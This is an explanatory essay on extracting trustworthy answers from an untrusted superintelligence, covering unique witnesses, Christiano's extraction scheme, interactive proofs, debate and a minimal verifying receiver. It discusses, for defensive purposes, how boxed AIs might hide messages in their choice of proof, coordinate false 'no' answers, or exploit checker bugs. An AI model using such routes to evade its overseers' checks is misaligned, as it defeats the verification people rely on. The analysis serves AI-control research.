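Leslie Valiant introduced the complexity class UP, short for "unambiguous polynomial time", in 1976. A yes-or-no question is in UP if some polynomial-time checker accepts exactly one witness whenever the answer is "yes" and none whenever it is "no". NP has the same definition except that a "yes" may have one or more witnesses. In the class coUP, every "no" has exactly one witness and a "yes" has none.

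In the yes-or-no version of factoring, the question is whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than k. Any such divisor is a witness, and there can be several. If N is 30 and k is 10, then 2, 3, 5 and 6 all qualify.

The complete list of prime factors, in increasing order and canonical form, is a better witness. The checker confirms that every number on the list is prime and that their product is N, then compares the smallest with k. For N = 3233, the list is 53, 61, which proves that the answer is "yes" if k is 60 and "no" if k is 50. Since every number has only one such list, the question is in both UP and coUP.

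The checker also has to test whether each factor is prime without help from the AI. If the AI had to send a proof that each factor was prime, it might be able to choose among several proofs. No such proof is needed, because in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena introduced a polynomial-time primality test that never gives a wrong answer.

Recovering an AES key from three known blocks does not meet the same standard, because UP requires every "yes" instance to have exactly one witness, and a few AES instances may have two keys that fit. The difference is negligible for an archive encrypted with a random key, but it matters when an adversary can choose the instance, as in the salamander and kitten example.

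In *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, Halberstadt wanted a universal problem with unique answers. If the yes-or-no form of such a problem were in UP and every NP question translated into it, UP and NP would be the same class, which nobody has proved or disproved. Route planning, scheduling and many other useful problems often have several valid answers, so whoever poses them must limit the AI's choice another way, such as by adding random conditions until only one answer is likely to remain.

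## Ways to force a single answer where many exist

Every theorem has infinitely many proofs, because anyone can pad a proof with unnecessary steps. An AI that can choose which proof to send can encode a message in the padding or in the order of the steps. People who want to use an untrusted superintelligence for more than factoring have therefore looked for ways to remove this choice without changing the problem.

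### One digit at a time

In Christiano's scheme from *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the owner learns through a one-bit filter, after exactly ten minutes, whether an AI has submitted a valid proof. The owner then uses a standard trick to rebuild a whole proof from these one-bit results, with a new AI for each question.

The owner treats proofs as strings of 0s and 1s. One AI has to find a proof one digit long, the next a proof two digits long, and so on until the filter reports a success. The owner now knows the length and asks whether any proof of that length begins with 0. If none does, the proof must begin with 1. The owner then moves on to the second digit.

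Suppose the shortest valid proofs of some theorem are 0110, 0111 and 1011. The filter returns "no" for lengths one, two and three and "yes" for length four. It then returns "yes" for proofs that begin with 0, "no" for 00 and 010, and "yes" for 0110. After eight questions the owner has the proof 0110, although no AI has sent it out of the box. It is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the AIs could find. If every AI submits a proof whenever it can, none of them can influence which one the owner gets.

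The cost is two questions per digit, or 20 million questions for a proof of ten million digits.

### Random constraints

Christiano also described a faster version, which needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The owner uses half of them to find the length, first asking for a proof of at most half a trillion digits, then halving the remaining range with each reply. Forty halvings are enough because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion.

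A commenter, jimrandomh, objected that so few yes-or-no answers cannot pick out the alphabetically first proof from so many strings. Christiano agreed and replied that the owner can get a random proof instead. Leslie Valiant, who had earlier introduced the class UP, published the technique with Vijay Vazirani in 1986.

The owner adds random constraints that have nothing to do with the theorem. For each one, the owner picks a random set of positions in the string and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in those positions must be even or odd. Each constraint rules out half of all strings. Suppose the valid proofs are 0010, 0111, 1001 and 1110. Requiring an even number of 1s in the first two positions leaves 0010 and 1110. Requiring an odd number in the last three positions then leaves only 0010.

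If there are N valid proofs, k constraints leave N ÷ 2ᵏ of them on average, so the owner needs roughly log₂ N constraints. Nobody knows N, but the owner can use another 40 questions to find the point at which adding constraints turns "yes" into "no". The last AI then sends an actual proof through the filter, and ideally only one string can pass.

With one or two constraints more than log₂ N, the chance that exactly one proof survives is at least one in eight, and the owner can try again with new constraints. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is at most about one in 800. The owner cannot see how many proofs survive an attempt, but could ask an AI for two different proofs that satisfy every constraint. Receiving them would show that the attempt had failed, but if the AI doesn't provide them, it may be withholding them.

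### The false "no"

The filter reports a proof only if the AI supplies one, so any AI can make it report "no" by withholding a proof it has. A "no" can therefore mean either that there is no proof or that the AI chose not to send one. The commenter apophenia pointed out that withholding proofs lets the AI send bits of its own choosing.

For example, suppose the owner uses the digit method to find any prime factor of 3233 with six binary digits. There are two, 53 (110101) and 61 (111101). In an honest search, the filter returns "yes" for factors that begin with 110, and the search ends at 53. If the AI asked about 110 submits nothing, the filter returns "no", the owner tries 111, and the search ends at 61. This answer and every "yes" are correct, but one false "no" determined which factor the owner got.

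With longer answers, the AIs can do more than choose between two primes. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested that they might all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message, and submit nothing whenever a truthful "yes" would lead the search away from that proof. To fit a 1,024-digit message, they would have to hide the shortest proof and all the slightly longer ones, which takes 1,024 false "no" reports in the slow version. The fast version determines the length in about 40 questions, so at most 40 AIs would have to take part.

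False reports also undermine the random constraints. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ valid proofs and the AIs pretend that none satisfies more than ten constraints, about 2⁹⁰ proofs can still pass the final filter, which leaves the last AI with 90 bits of free choice.

### Whether separate AIs would cooperate

Christiano expected the threat of destruction to keep the AIs honest, because an AI that gave a false "no" would be sacrificing itself for the others.

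Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that the AIs could coordinate without any contact. Each could work out that the others were in the same position and reasoning the same way, and all could settle on the same obvious plan. They would not need to share a goal. The commenter nshepperd imagined one AI that wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets. Together they could steer the search towards a proof that tricks its reader into building a free AI that makes some of each. Each AI would get less than it would by ruling alone, but possibly enough to outweigh the punishment.

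Researchers have since studied this kind of cooperation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models similar agents with different values in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. An agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that others like it will do the same, so all of them can gain. The model does not show that a real AI would reason this way, but Christiano's scheme is safe only if it would not.

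Christiano answered that he would happily let the AIs talk to one another, because none could offer another anything worth being destroyed for. This depends on the AIs' goals, since one that cares only about making its first paperclip as soon as possible has no use for a share of the world later. He thought it would be far easier to build an AI with such a simple goal than one that shares human values. Jimrandomh agreed that AIs with these preferences would not cooperate, but doubted that real AIs would have them. For instance, an AI might expect that its allies could undo its punishment after taking over.

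Christiano later noted a deeper problem, which is that nobody can prove what a rational agent will do. Even an AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back if it suspected that it was a simulation and that its keepers would press the real button only if the simulated AI held back. The commenter cousin_it had made a similar point about an AI that considers every world in which it might exist. Such an AI could infer that humans run many AIs in boxes, or even that aliens have built another AI that might help it, and act accordingly.

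In April 2012 Wei Dai asked whether Christiano still believed in the scheme, and pointed him to Dai's puzzle *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In the puzzle, an AI that values only paperclips controls a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. The universe can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, an AI that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either AI knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing that whichever got control would give it to the other. For the paperclip AI, the deal replaces a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips with a 50% chance of 10²⁰. The puzzle is whether it should keep to that deal after calculating the digit and learning that it has control.

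The AIs in Christiano's scheme are in a similar position. Until an AI has searched, it doesn't know whether the kind of proof it has to find exists. If none exists, the owner will destroy the AI whatever it does. Before searching, it might favour a deal in which the AIs that could save themselves give a false "no" for the benefit of all. If it still honours the deal after searching, the owner's threat has failed.

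Christiano replied to Dai that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme does not work. The puzzle was harder to settle, and one of the commenters who discussed it at length argued for keeping control, changed his mind more than once and finally admitted he was confused. Christiano worked on a variant of the puzzle in 2013, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a solution that "seems to work". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) An owner who relied on the extraction scheme would be betting on how a superintelligence resolves questions that the scheme's human critics could not.

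### A "no" that the checker can test

Asking for the smaller prime factor involves no such bet. Suppose the owner searches for a factor of 3233 again, with a checker that accepts only a prime factor whose square is less than 3233. A false "no" for 110 still sends the owner to 111, but the checker rejects 61 because 61² is 3721. The search ends without an answer, so the AIs have managed to refuse but not to substitute an answer of their own.

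The checker can also catch the lie itself if every AI has to send the complete list of prime factors, because that list is a witness for "no" as well as for "yes". The smaller prime on the list, 53, is 110101 in binary, so the checker reports "yes" when the owner asks whether it starts with 110 and "no" for 111. If an AI sends nothing, the checker reports a refusal instead of a "no", and the owner can stop the search rather than follow it to a different answer.

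(Nobody would really ask for a prime digit by digit in this way, since the first list already contains every digit.)

For most hard problems in NP, nobody knows a short witness that shows the answer is "no". For example, a valid proof shorter than a million digits shows that a theorem has a proof of that length, but nobody knows a comparable piece of data that would show it has none.

### Proving that an answer comes first

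The owner could instead ask for the first answer in some fixed order and make the AI prove that no other answer comes before it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Oscar_Cunningham suggested that the AI send a solution along with a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check the proof and release only the solution.

Christiano doubted that an AI could show it had found the shortest proof of a theorem. He wanted to use AIs that were very intelligent but not all-knowing, and such an AI might be able to prove a hard theorem but unable to rule out a shorter proof. A program could in principle test every shorter string, as another commenter observed, but that becomes impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ strings, or proofs of roughly 70 binary digits. Christiano thought a proof that no shorter one existed would probably be too long for anyone to check, however clever the AI was.

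*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post from 2022, suggests avoiding the length of such a proof by using an interactive proof, in which a checker asks the AI partly random questions and is very unlikely to accept a false claim. Interactive proofs can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the first proof of a given theorem up to some maximum length is one of these problems, because a program can test the strings in order, reusing the same memory each time.

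The owner could therefore ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, or keep Christiano's digit-by-digit questions and require an interactive proof of every "no". Only one string is acceptable in either case, and the checker almost never accepts a false "no". The owner no longer needs to know what the AIs want or whether they are cooperating.

It is uncertain how much extra computation this requires of the AI. The post acknowledges that it might make the method useless or leave a careful team far behind its competitors. The theory guarantees only that the AI can compute its side of the conversation with a moderate amount of memory, which could still take longer than the age of the universe.

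One brilliant idea may be enough to find a proof of a theorem, but to show that this proof comes first, the AI must rule out every earlier string, including any that proves the theorem by an argument nobody has thought of. The method is easiest to carry out for small problems, where the owner hardly needs an AI. For example, a schedule that depends on 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion versions, and an ordinary computer can check them in order and stop at the first acceptable one. A superintelligence would be useful for problems that are too large to search that way but have enough structure for it to prove that an answer comes first. Nobody knows how many useful problems are like that.

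### Scrambling the question

In *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment*, Halberstadt instead proposes letting the AI choose among the valid answers, but disguising the question so that the AI can't tell what its choice would do.

His example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The AI must match the points of one graph with the points of another so that linked points always correspond to linked points. The owner renames all the points at random before giving the AI the graphs, then translates the AI's matching back into the original names.

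Suppose both graphs are squares. There are eight ways to match them, because one square can be turned to four positions and also flipped over. The AI can choose any of the eight, but the random names make each equally likely once the owner translates the answer back. This is true even if the AI knows which two graphs the owner started with, because the valid matchings differ only by a symmetry of the graph and the renaming hides which symmetric position is which. For this problem, scrambling therefore removes all of the AI's influence over which valid matching the owner gets.

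Halberstadt believed this was the universal problem he had been looking for, except that it had many answers. As he defined it, though, the task is graph isomorphism, which nobody has shown to be that general. Finding a copy of one graph inside a larger one is general enough, but the disguise is weaker there. For example, a large graph might contain two triangles, one attached to a point with a hundred links and the other in a remote part of the graph. The AI can tell them apart whatever the points are called, because renaming points does not change the graph's shape. If it knows what the graph represents, it can pick the triangle that suits its aims.

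Halberstadt described how this might go wrong. Suppose that many of the questions include the whole of Wikipedia, translated into graph form. The AI notices the recurring structure and eventually decodes it. It finds an article about itself, which mentions a test problem it is often given. It waits for that problem to arrive, works out how the owner has renamed the points, and chooses an answer that will start a nuclear war when translated back. Halberstadt had no idea how likely this was, but considered this risk better than a situation where disaster is the default.

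A commenter replied that disguise achieves little against an AI that knows enough about the world to guess the question, and people would then have to hope it did not care. Erasing the AI's memory after each question would stop it from comparing questions, but a single question containing an encyclopedia might still give it enough knowledge to guess. Scrambling is hard to rely on against an adversary with unlimited skill at finding patterns unless there is a proof, as with the squares, that it hides everything that matters.

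### Encryption with one valid ciphertext

Cryptographers have found that uniqueness also protects people from software that has been tampered with. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway, 2014) considers an agency that secretly replaces someone's encryption program with one that leaks the key.

Most encryption programs use fresh random numbers, so the same message has many valid ciphertexts. The altered program can re-encrypt each message until a secret test of the ciphertext, which only the agency can perform, gives the next bit of the key. This takes two attempts on average. The recipient can still decrypt every message, and after 128 messages the agency has a 128-bit key. Simmons's prisoners used much the same trick to hide an escape plan in their signatures.

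The defence is an encryption scheme that allows only one ciphertext for a given key, message and place in the sequence. One way to build it is to replace the random number with a counter that the recipient also keeps. The altered program can then produce only the same ciphertext as the original program, or something that the recipient's software will reject. Bellare and his co-authors proved that such schemes resist this kind of tampering as long as the altered program's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly.

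Jean Paul Degabriele, Pooya Farshim and Bertram Poettering questioned that condition in 2015. An altered program could behave correctly until it met one rare message chosen by the agency, and then send the key in place of a ciphertext. The recipient would see only one failed message, and by then the agency would have intercepted the key. The organisation with the lost archive is better placed than that recipient, because its checker examines the AI's answer before anything leaves the box and can delete a wrong one before anyone sees it.

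## Checks that hold against an adversary of any ability

Deleting wrong answers protects the organisation only if its checker recognises them, and a superintelligence will look for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. How well the checker resists depends on its kind of soundness. If its soundness is exact, no wrong answer ever passes. If it is probabilistic, a wrong answer may pass by chance, but an adversary's skill cannot improve the odds. If it is computational, it holds only against adversaries that cannot solve certain hard problems, and a superintelligence may be able to solve them.

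### Exact checks

Division is an exact check, because no AI can change the remainder. Encrypting known plaintext with a proposed AES key and comparing the result with the known ciphertext is just as exact, even when more than one key passes.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to state the greatest common divisor of two numbers of up to 10,000 and give a proof that can be checked exactly. For 48 and 18, the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers such as −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

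The best version gave the right answer for 98.6% of test pairs and proved it for 96%. A model with ordinary training was right 99.8% of the time but gave no proofs. The 96% is an average over inputs like those in training, for a model that its developers had trained to cooperate. The guarantee against wrong answers covers every input and every AI, including a hostile one.

An exact check can still leave the AI a choice of proofs. The pair 2 and −5 also proves that the answer is 6, as do infinitely many other pairs, and an AI could hide a message in the pair it sends. The checker should therefore forward the 6 and delete the proof.

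### Checks that use secret random choices

Some claims have no known short witness, but a checker can test them by asking questions that the AI cannot predict. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) borrows an example from a textbook. A man tells a colour-blind woman that two wallets have different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the wallets are identical, he can only guess, however clever he is, unless he can find out how the coin fell. His chance of guessing right 100 times in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

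This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can make random choices. An honest prover must convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

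The sum-check protocol lets a checker confirm a total that it could never add up itself. For example, the formula f(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 0 when x and y are both 0, and equals 1 when either or both are 1. Its values over the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 3. Suppose the AI claims they add up to 4.

1. The checker asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The AI needs a formula whose values add up to 4, so it sends 2x + 1.
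2. The checker picks x at random from 0 to 100 and gets 7. The AI's formula gives 15, but the true value is 8. The AI now has to defend 15.
3. The checker asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The AI needs 15, so it has to send another false formula.
4. The checker picks y at random from 0 to 100, works out f(7, y) for itself and compares the result with the AI's formula.

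The checker accepts only formulas whose graphs are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. Each random choice therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where the AI's false formula agrees with the true one. Over the two choices, x and y, the AI escapes detection with a probability of at most about 2%, and drawing them from a wider range makes this as small as needed. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ combinations to add up, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the protocol needs only 300 rounds. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) reports a machine-checked proof that the method is sound.

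Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can settle exactly the yes-or-no questions that a computer with limited memory but unlimited time can answer. Under this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, an AI could convince a weak checker that a formula has no solution, or that one side can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, although the checker could never work out either fact alone. The proposal to make an AI prove that its answer comes first in some order relies on this theorem.

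The guarantee against false claims assumes that the AI cannot predict the checker's random choices. Ordinary software produces random numbers by stretching a short secret seed with a cipher or a hash function. An AI that can break the cipher or hash function might work out the next question from earlier ones. A checker for a superintelligence should therefore take its random bits from a physical source, such as coin tosses or electronic noise.

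### Checks that rest on hard problems

Cryptographers can make proofs much shorter if they give up protection against adversaries of unlimited ability. Joe Kilian published the basic method in 1992, and it works for any claim in NP. The AI rewrites its proof in a redundant form, in which any error affects so many places that a checker reading a few at random will probably notice. The rewritten proof may be too long to send, so the AI hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left. This value, called the root, is perhaps 256 bits long. The AI must send the root before the checker reveals which pieces it will read. For a proof with a billion pieces, the AI then sends each requested piece along with about 30 hashes that connect it to the root.

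The root is meant to stop the AI from changing its proof after it learns the questions. Different pieces with the same hash inevitably exist, so the method is safe only if nobody can find them. An AI that could find them might prepare several versions of a piece under the same root and show whichever one the checker would accept.

Some checks depend on factoring. *A Novel Preprocessing-Free Proofless Verifiable Computation Scheme from Integer Factoring* (Dalton, Thomas and Cheung) describes one for arithmetic done by an untrusted computer. Suppose the checker wants the remainder when 1234 × 567 is divided by 3233, and keeps secret that 3233 = 53 × 61. The computer returns the right answer, 1350. The checker repeats the multiplication using remainders on division by 53, which are smaller numbers, and gets 25. It accepts 1350 because 1350 also leaves 25 when divided by 53.

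An AI that has factored 3233 into 53 × 61 can send 1403 instead of the correct answer. The two differ by 53, so they leave the same remainder when divided by 53, and the false answer passes the check. If the checker chooses at random between 53 and 61, the false answer still passes half the time. With primes of realistic size, producing a wrong answer that passes is at least as hard as factoring their product, so the check protects against anyone who cannot factor it.

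The organisation with the lost archive is asking its AI to factor a 2,048-bit number. If the AI succeeds, the organisation learns that it cannot rely on any check of this kind. Recovering an AES key would be less direct evidence against hash functions, since nobody has shown that a method for breaking one must work on the other. But people trust both mainly because human attacks have failed, which is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

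Division, encryption of known plaintext, mechanical proof checking and interactive proofs with truly random questions remain sound whatever mathematics the AI discovers. Hash-based certificates and digital signatures might also hold, but the organisation could not know whether they did.

### Numbers built to fool a test

The exact polynomial-time primality test of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena is slow, so most cryptographic software uses the probabilistic Miller–Rabin test, which can make mistakes. Miller–Rabin picks a number called the base, raises it to a power that depends on the number under test, and checks for a remainder that a prime could never leave.

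For 2047, the power is 1023, half of 2046. If 2047 were prime, any base from 1 to 2046 raised to that power would leave a remainder of 1 or 2046 when divided by 2047. Base 2 leaves 1, so 2047 passes the test with that base. But 2047 is 23 × 89, and it fails with base 3. It passes with only 242 of the 2,046 bases.

An odd composite number passes the Miller–Rabin test with at most a quarter of its possible bases. If the program picks each base at random, the chance that a composite number passes t rounds is at most (1/4)ᵗ, which is 2⁻⁸⁰ for 40 rounds. But most large composite numbers fail with nearly every base, so a program that tests its own randomly chosen numbers can reach 2⁻⁸⁰ with far fewer rounds. Many programs use these lower round counts even when the number comes from someone else.

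Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues built composite numbers to exploit this in *Prime and Prejudice* (2018). OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, advertised an error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰, but by default it ran only two rounds on large numbers and accepted the researchers' 2,048-bit composites with probability 1/16. An attacker who can keep trying would need about 16 attempts on average.

Other libraries did worse because an attacker could predict their bases. GNU GMP started its random number generator from the same state each time, so the researchers could construct a 1,024-bit composite that always passed 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt and several others took their bases from a fixed list of primes. A composite that passes with every base on the list will pass the test however many rounds such a library runs.

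The data-transfer tool socat had a built-in 1,024-bit number that was supposed to be prime but was composite. Its maintainers replaced the number after learning this. They did not know how their predecessors had chosen it and could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different kind of test and takes about as long as three Miller–Rabin rounds. Libraries that keep Miller–Rabin should choose unpredictable bases and run enough rounds for the worst case. Massimo and Paterson later designed a simple test whose guarantee covers all inputs, not just random ones (*A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*).

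No known composite number passes the Baillie–PSW test, but nobody has proved that none exists. The test is reasonable protection against people, but a superintelligence might find such a number. For a key from a superintelligence, it would be better to run at least 40 Miller–Rabin rounds with bases from a physical random source, or to use the slower exact test.

A weak primality test is good enough if the organisation made N properly, because the AI can only send divisors of N, and the rules on length and size already exclude all of them except p. But suppose a stranger built N from four 512-bit primes, chosen so that the product of any two passes the test. There are three ways to split N into two such products, so the AI could choose among three acceptable answers.

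### When the question includes human judgement

Interactive proofs usually require a complete mathematical description of the computation. AI safety researchers would also like to check work that depends on human judgment, such as whether every clause in a long contract is sound. They treat the person as a black box that the checker can question but not describe mathematically. The sum-check protocol cannot handle this directly, because it needs a formula that also gives values for inputs other than 0 and 1, such as 7, and a person's yes-or-no answers don't provide one.

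Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to judge. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, even when the computation consults a black box.

Later work limits the honest debater's computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives protocols in which an honest debater running in polynomial time can beat a dishonest one with unlimited time, while the judge consults the black box only a few times. Beth Barnes had pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater might build an argument so complicated that its equally capable opponent could not find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025)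 gives a protocol that deals with this problem for stable arguments, roughly those in which small changes to individual steps do not change the conclusion.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, and that one of them must tell the truth. Two hostile superintelligences could agree to support the same false answer, just as the AIs in Christiano's proof-extraction scheme might cooperate.

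Chen and colleagues therefore use one AI. No single-AI method can work efficiently for every computation with a black box, because the result might depend on every answer from the box, and the checker would have to repeat them all. Chen and colleagues assume that the result would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong. If that share is 1%, the checker can ask the person to repeat 200 judgements picked at random. An AI that falsified more than 1% of all the judgements would escape detection with a probability of at most about 13%, and ten independent runs would reduce this to about two in a billion.

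The version with this simple spot check uses Kilian's hash tree, so it holds only against an AI with limited computing power. Two other versions hold against an AI of unlimited ability but take more rounds. The paper reports no experiments, and it is not clear how many real tasks tolerate errors in this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which human judges often fail to do.

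### A copy with one dangerous mistake

The blog post *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* applies interactive proofs to a program that an AI wrote. In its scenario, a user asks a superintelligence for a fast copy of a slow but trusted process, such as a panel of experts. The copy might be right on almost every input but make a catastrophic mistake on one. The post proves that a user with limited computing power can guard against this if the trusted process belongs to a known class of simple functions and the dangerous input is random.

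The user first runs the trusted process on a random sample of inputs. Many functions in the class may fit the results, so the AI counts them and gives an interactive proof of the count. If the sample is large enough, every function that fits the results agrees with the trusted process on nearly all inputs. Later, each time the user runs the copy, the AI has to prove that a large share of those functions give the same answer as the copy. If it doesn't, the user discards the answer.

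Suppose 1,000 functions fit the sample and 990 of them agree with the experts on the dangerous input. If the copy gives a different answer there, at most ten functions can agree with it. The AI will almost certainly fail to prove that hundreds do, whatever its ability.

The post acknowledges that this is far from practical, because the AI has to do extremely hard computations and take part every time anyone uses the copy. The proof also fails if the AI can choose the dangerous input, because it could pick one of the rare inputs on which many of the fitting functions disagree with the experts. OpenSSL had a similar weakness, since its error rate held for random numbers but not for numbers an adversary had chosen.

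### What the checker is asked to confirm

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on alignment, raises a more basic difficulty in *Theory and AI Alignment*. The team there hoped that theorems such as IP = PSPACE might show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. He cautions that these theorems apply only to claims stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" that way. He suggests that this may be "like, 90% of the problem", though he still hopes the approach will lead to something.

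*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* proposes that each generation of AI use interactive proofs to show that the next is safe, with a chance of error as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But it acknowledges that the field has no precise definition of safety, so there is not yet a claim to prove.

Even the test with the two wallets can confirm the wrong thing. If both wallets are red but one has a scratch, the man can use the scratch to pass all 100 rounds. This gives the woman excellent evidence that he can tell the wallets apart, but no evidence that their colours differ. The lost key doesn't have this problem, because "this number divides N" is already a mathematical statement and the checker tests exactly that statement.

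## The checking program and the path the answer takes to it

Dividing N by p is an exact check, but a computer has to do the division, and it first has to read bytes that a hostile superintelligence chose. If those bytes trigger a bug in the software that reads them, the AI might take control of the checker, and the fact that only one answer is correct would then offer no protection.

### What the organisation has to trust

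The answer first crosses a link from the AI's computer to the checker. An ordinary network connection is a poor choice because network software handles many kinds of message in both directions, and any part of that software could contain a fault. A safer link is an optical fibre with a light source at the AI's end and only a sensor at the other, so no data can travel back.

An input reader then turns the bytes into a number. Code of this kind has caused some of the worst security failures. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, web servers used the length given in a message without checking it, so they could send back pieces of their memory, including private keys.

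The division usually relies on a shared arithmetic library, because the numbers are too long for a processor to handle in one step. GMP is one of the most common libraries. Its versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can give unsound results in rare cases, according to the version 4.34.0 release notes (2026) for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The organisation also has to trust the compiler, which translates the checker's source code into machine instructions, and the processor that carries them out. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, because a table in the chip lacked a few entries. Finally, the display has to show the verdict the checker reached.

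### A receiver for 128 bytes

The organisation can shrink most of these parts by building a separate receiver, a simple computer that runs one short program and has no operating system. Before anyone switches on the AI, staff load the receiver with their own copy of N. It then does the following:

1. Read exactly 128 bytes from the link and ignore anything after them. If fewer have arrived by a fixed deadline, the result is "no answer".
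2. Treat the bytes as a single whole number p, with the most significant byte first.
3. Check that p is greater than 1.
4. Check that p² is no greater than N.
5. Divide N by p and check that the remainder is 0.
6. If every test succeeds, pass p to the decryption program. Otherwise pass on a fixed "no answer" notice.
7. Destroy everything else.

In a toy version with N = 3233 and a one-byte answer, 53 passes. The larger prime, 61, fails at step 4, and 54 fails at step 5 because it leaves a remainder of 47. Step 3 rejects 0 and 1, and it has to come before the division because dividing by zero makes many programs crash, which is an outcome nobody planned for.

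Because the answer has a fixed length, the AI cannot misstate its length or add a message after it. There are no headers, so the receiver needs no code to work out the format or version. Every string of 128 bytes is a valid number, so no input can be malformed, and the receiver doesn't need error-handling code, which programmers tend to test least.

Using the organisation's own copy of N stops the AI from substituting a more convenient number. The notice is fixed because error messages often repeat part of the input that caused them, and a rejected answer could contain 128 characters of text. For the same reason, the receiver keeps no log of rejected strings. Staff see only a green or a red lamp, so no software has to display anything the AI sent.

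The primality tests, which matter if N might have more than two prime factors, take more code. After the receiver accepts a number, a second computer can run these tests on it before the decryption program gets it.

Division is the most complicated step in the receiver, but its result can be checked by multiplication. The receiver can compute the quotient q by any method, multiply p by q using long multiplication, and compare the product with N. For two 128-byte numbers, this takes 16,384 single-byte multiplications, plus the carrying, and about a page of code. A bug in the division can then make the receiver reject the right answer, but not accept a wrong one.

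Programmers can also test a scaled-down version exhaustively. With two bytes for N and one for p, there are about 16.8 million possible cases, which a laptop can test in seconds. If both versions use the same code with a different length setting, this test would miss few mistakes, though passing it does not prove that the full-size version is correct.

### Why not accept a key file?

Asking the AI for an ordinary private-key file that existing software can open would be more convenient. The usual RSA format contains nine numbers: a version number, N, the public and private exponents, both primes, and three values that speed up decryption. A label and a stated length precede each number, and programs often convert the whole file into text between two header lines.

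| | 128-byte receiver | Standard key file |
|---|---|---|
| Length | always the same | varies, and the file states the length of each part |
| Contents | p | nine numbers, all of which the organisation knows or can compute from p |
| Acceptable answers | one | many, because several private exponents work |
| Room for a message | none | text outside the header lines, and in some formats a comment |
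| Software that reads it | about a page of code | a general library that also reads many other formats |

If the decryption software requires a key file, the organisation can write its own program to make one from p. The only part of the file that comes from the AI is then p, a number that has passed every test.

### Small kernels

People who build proof assistants have long faced a similar problem. A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Much of it is elaborate software for finding proofs, which is bound to contain mistakes. Designers therefore leave the checking to a small part called the kernel, which compares each step with the rules of logic. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the rest doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

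This principle is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath proof-checking project in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. A sceptic can then read that program, or write another one, without understanding how the assistant found the proof. The receiver applies the same idea to an AI that finds factors.

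The best-known current example is Lean, which AI companies now use to check mathematics that their models write. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel has no soundness bugs, which are bugs that let it accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out that accepting one false statement is enough to make Lean's other results unreliable, because any statement follows logically from a false one.

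### Faults around Lean's kernel

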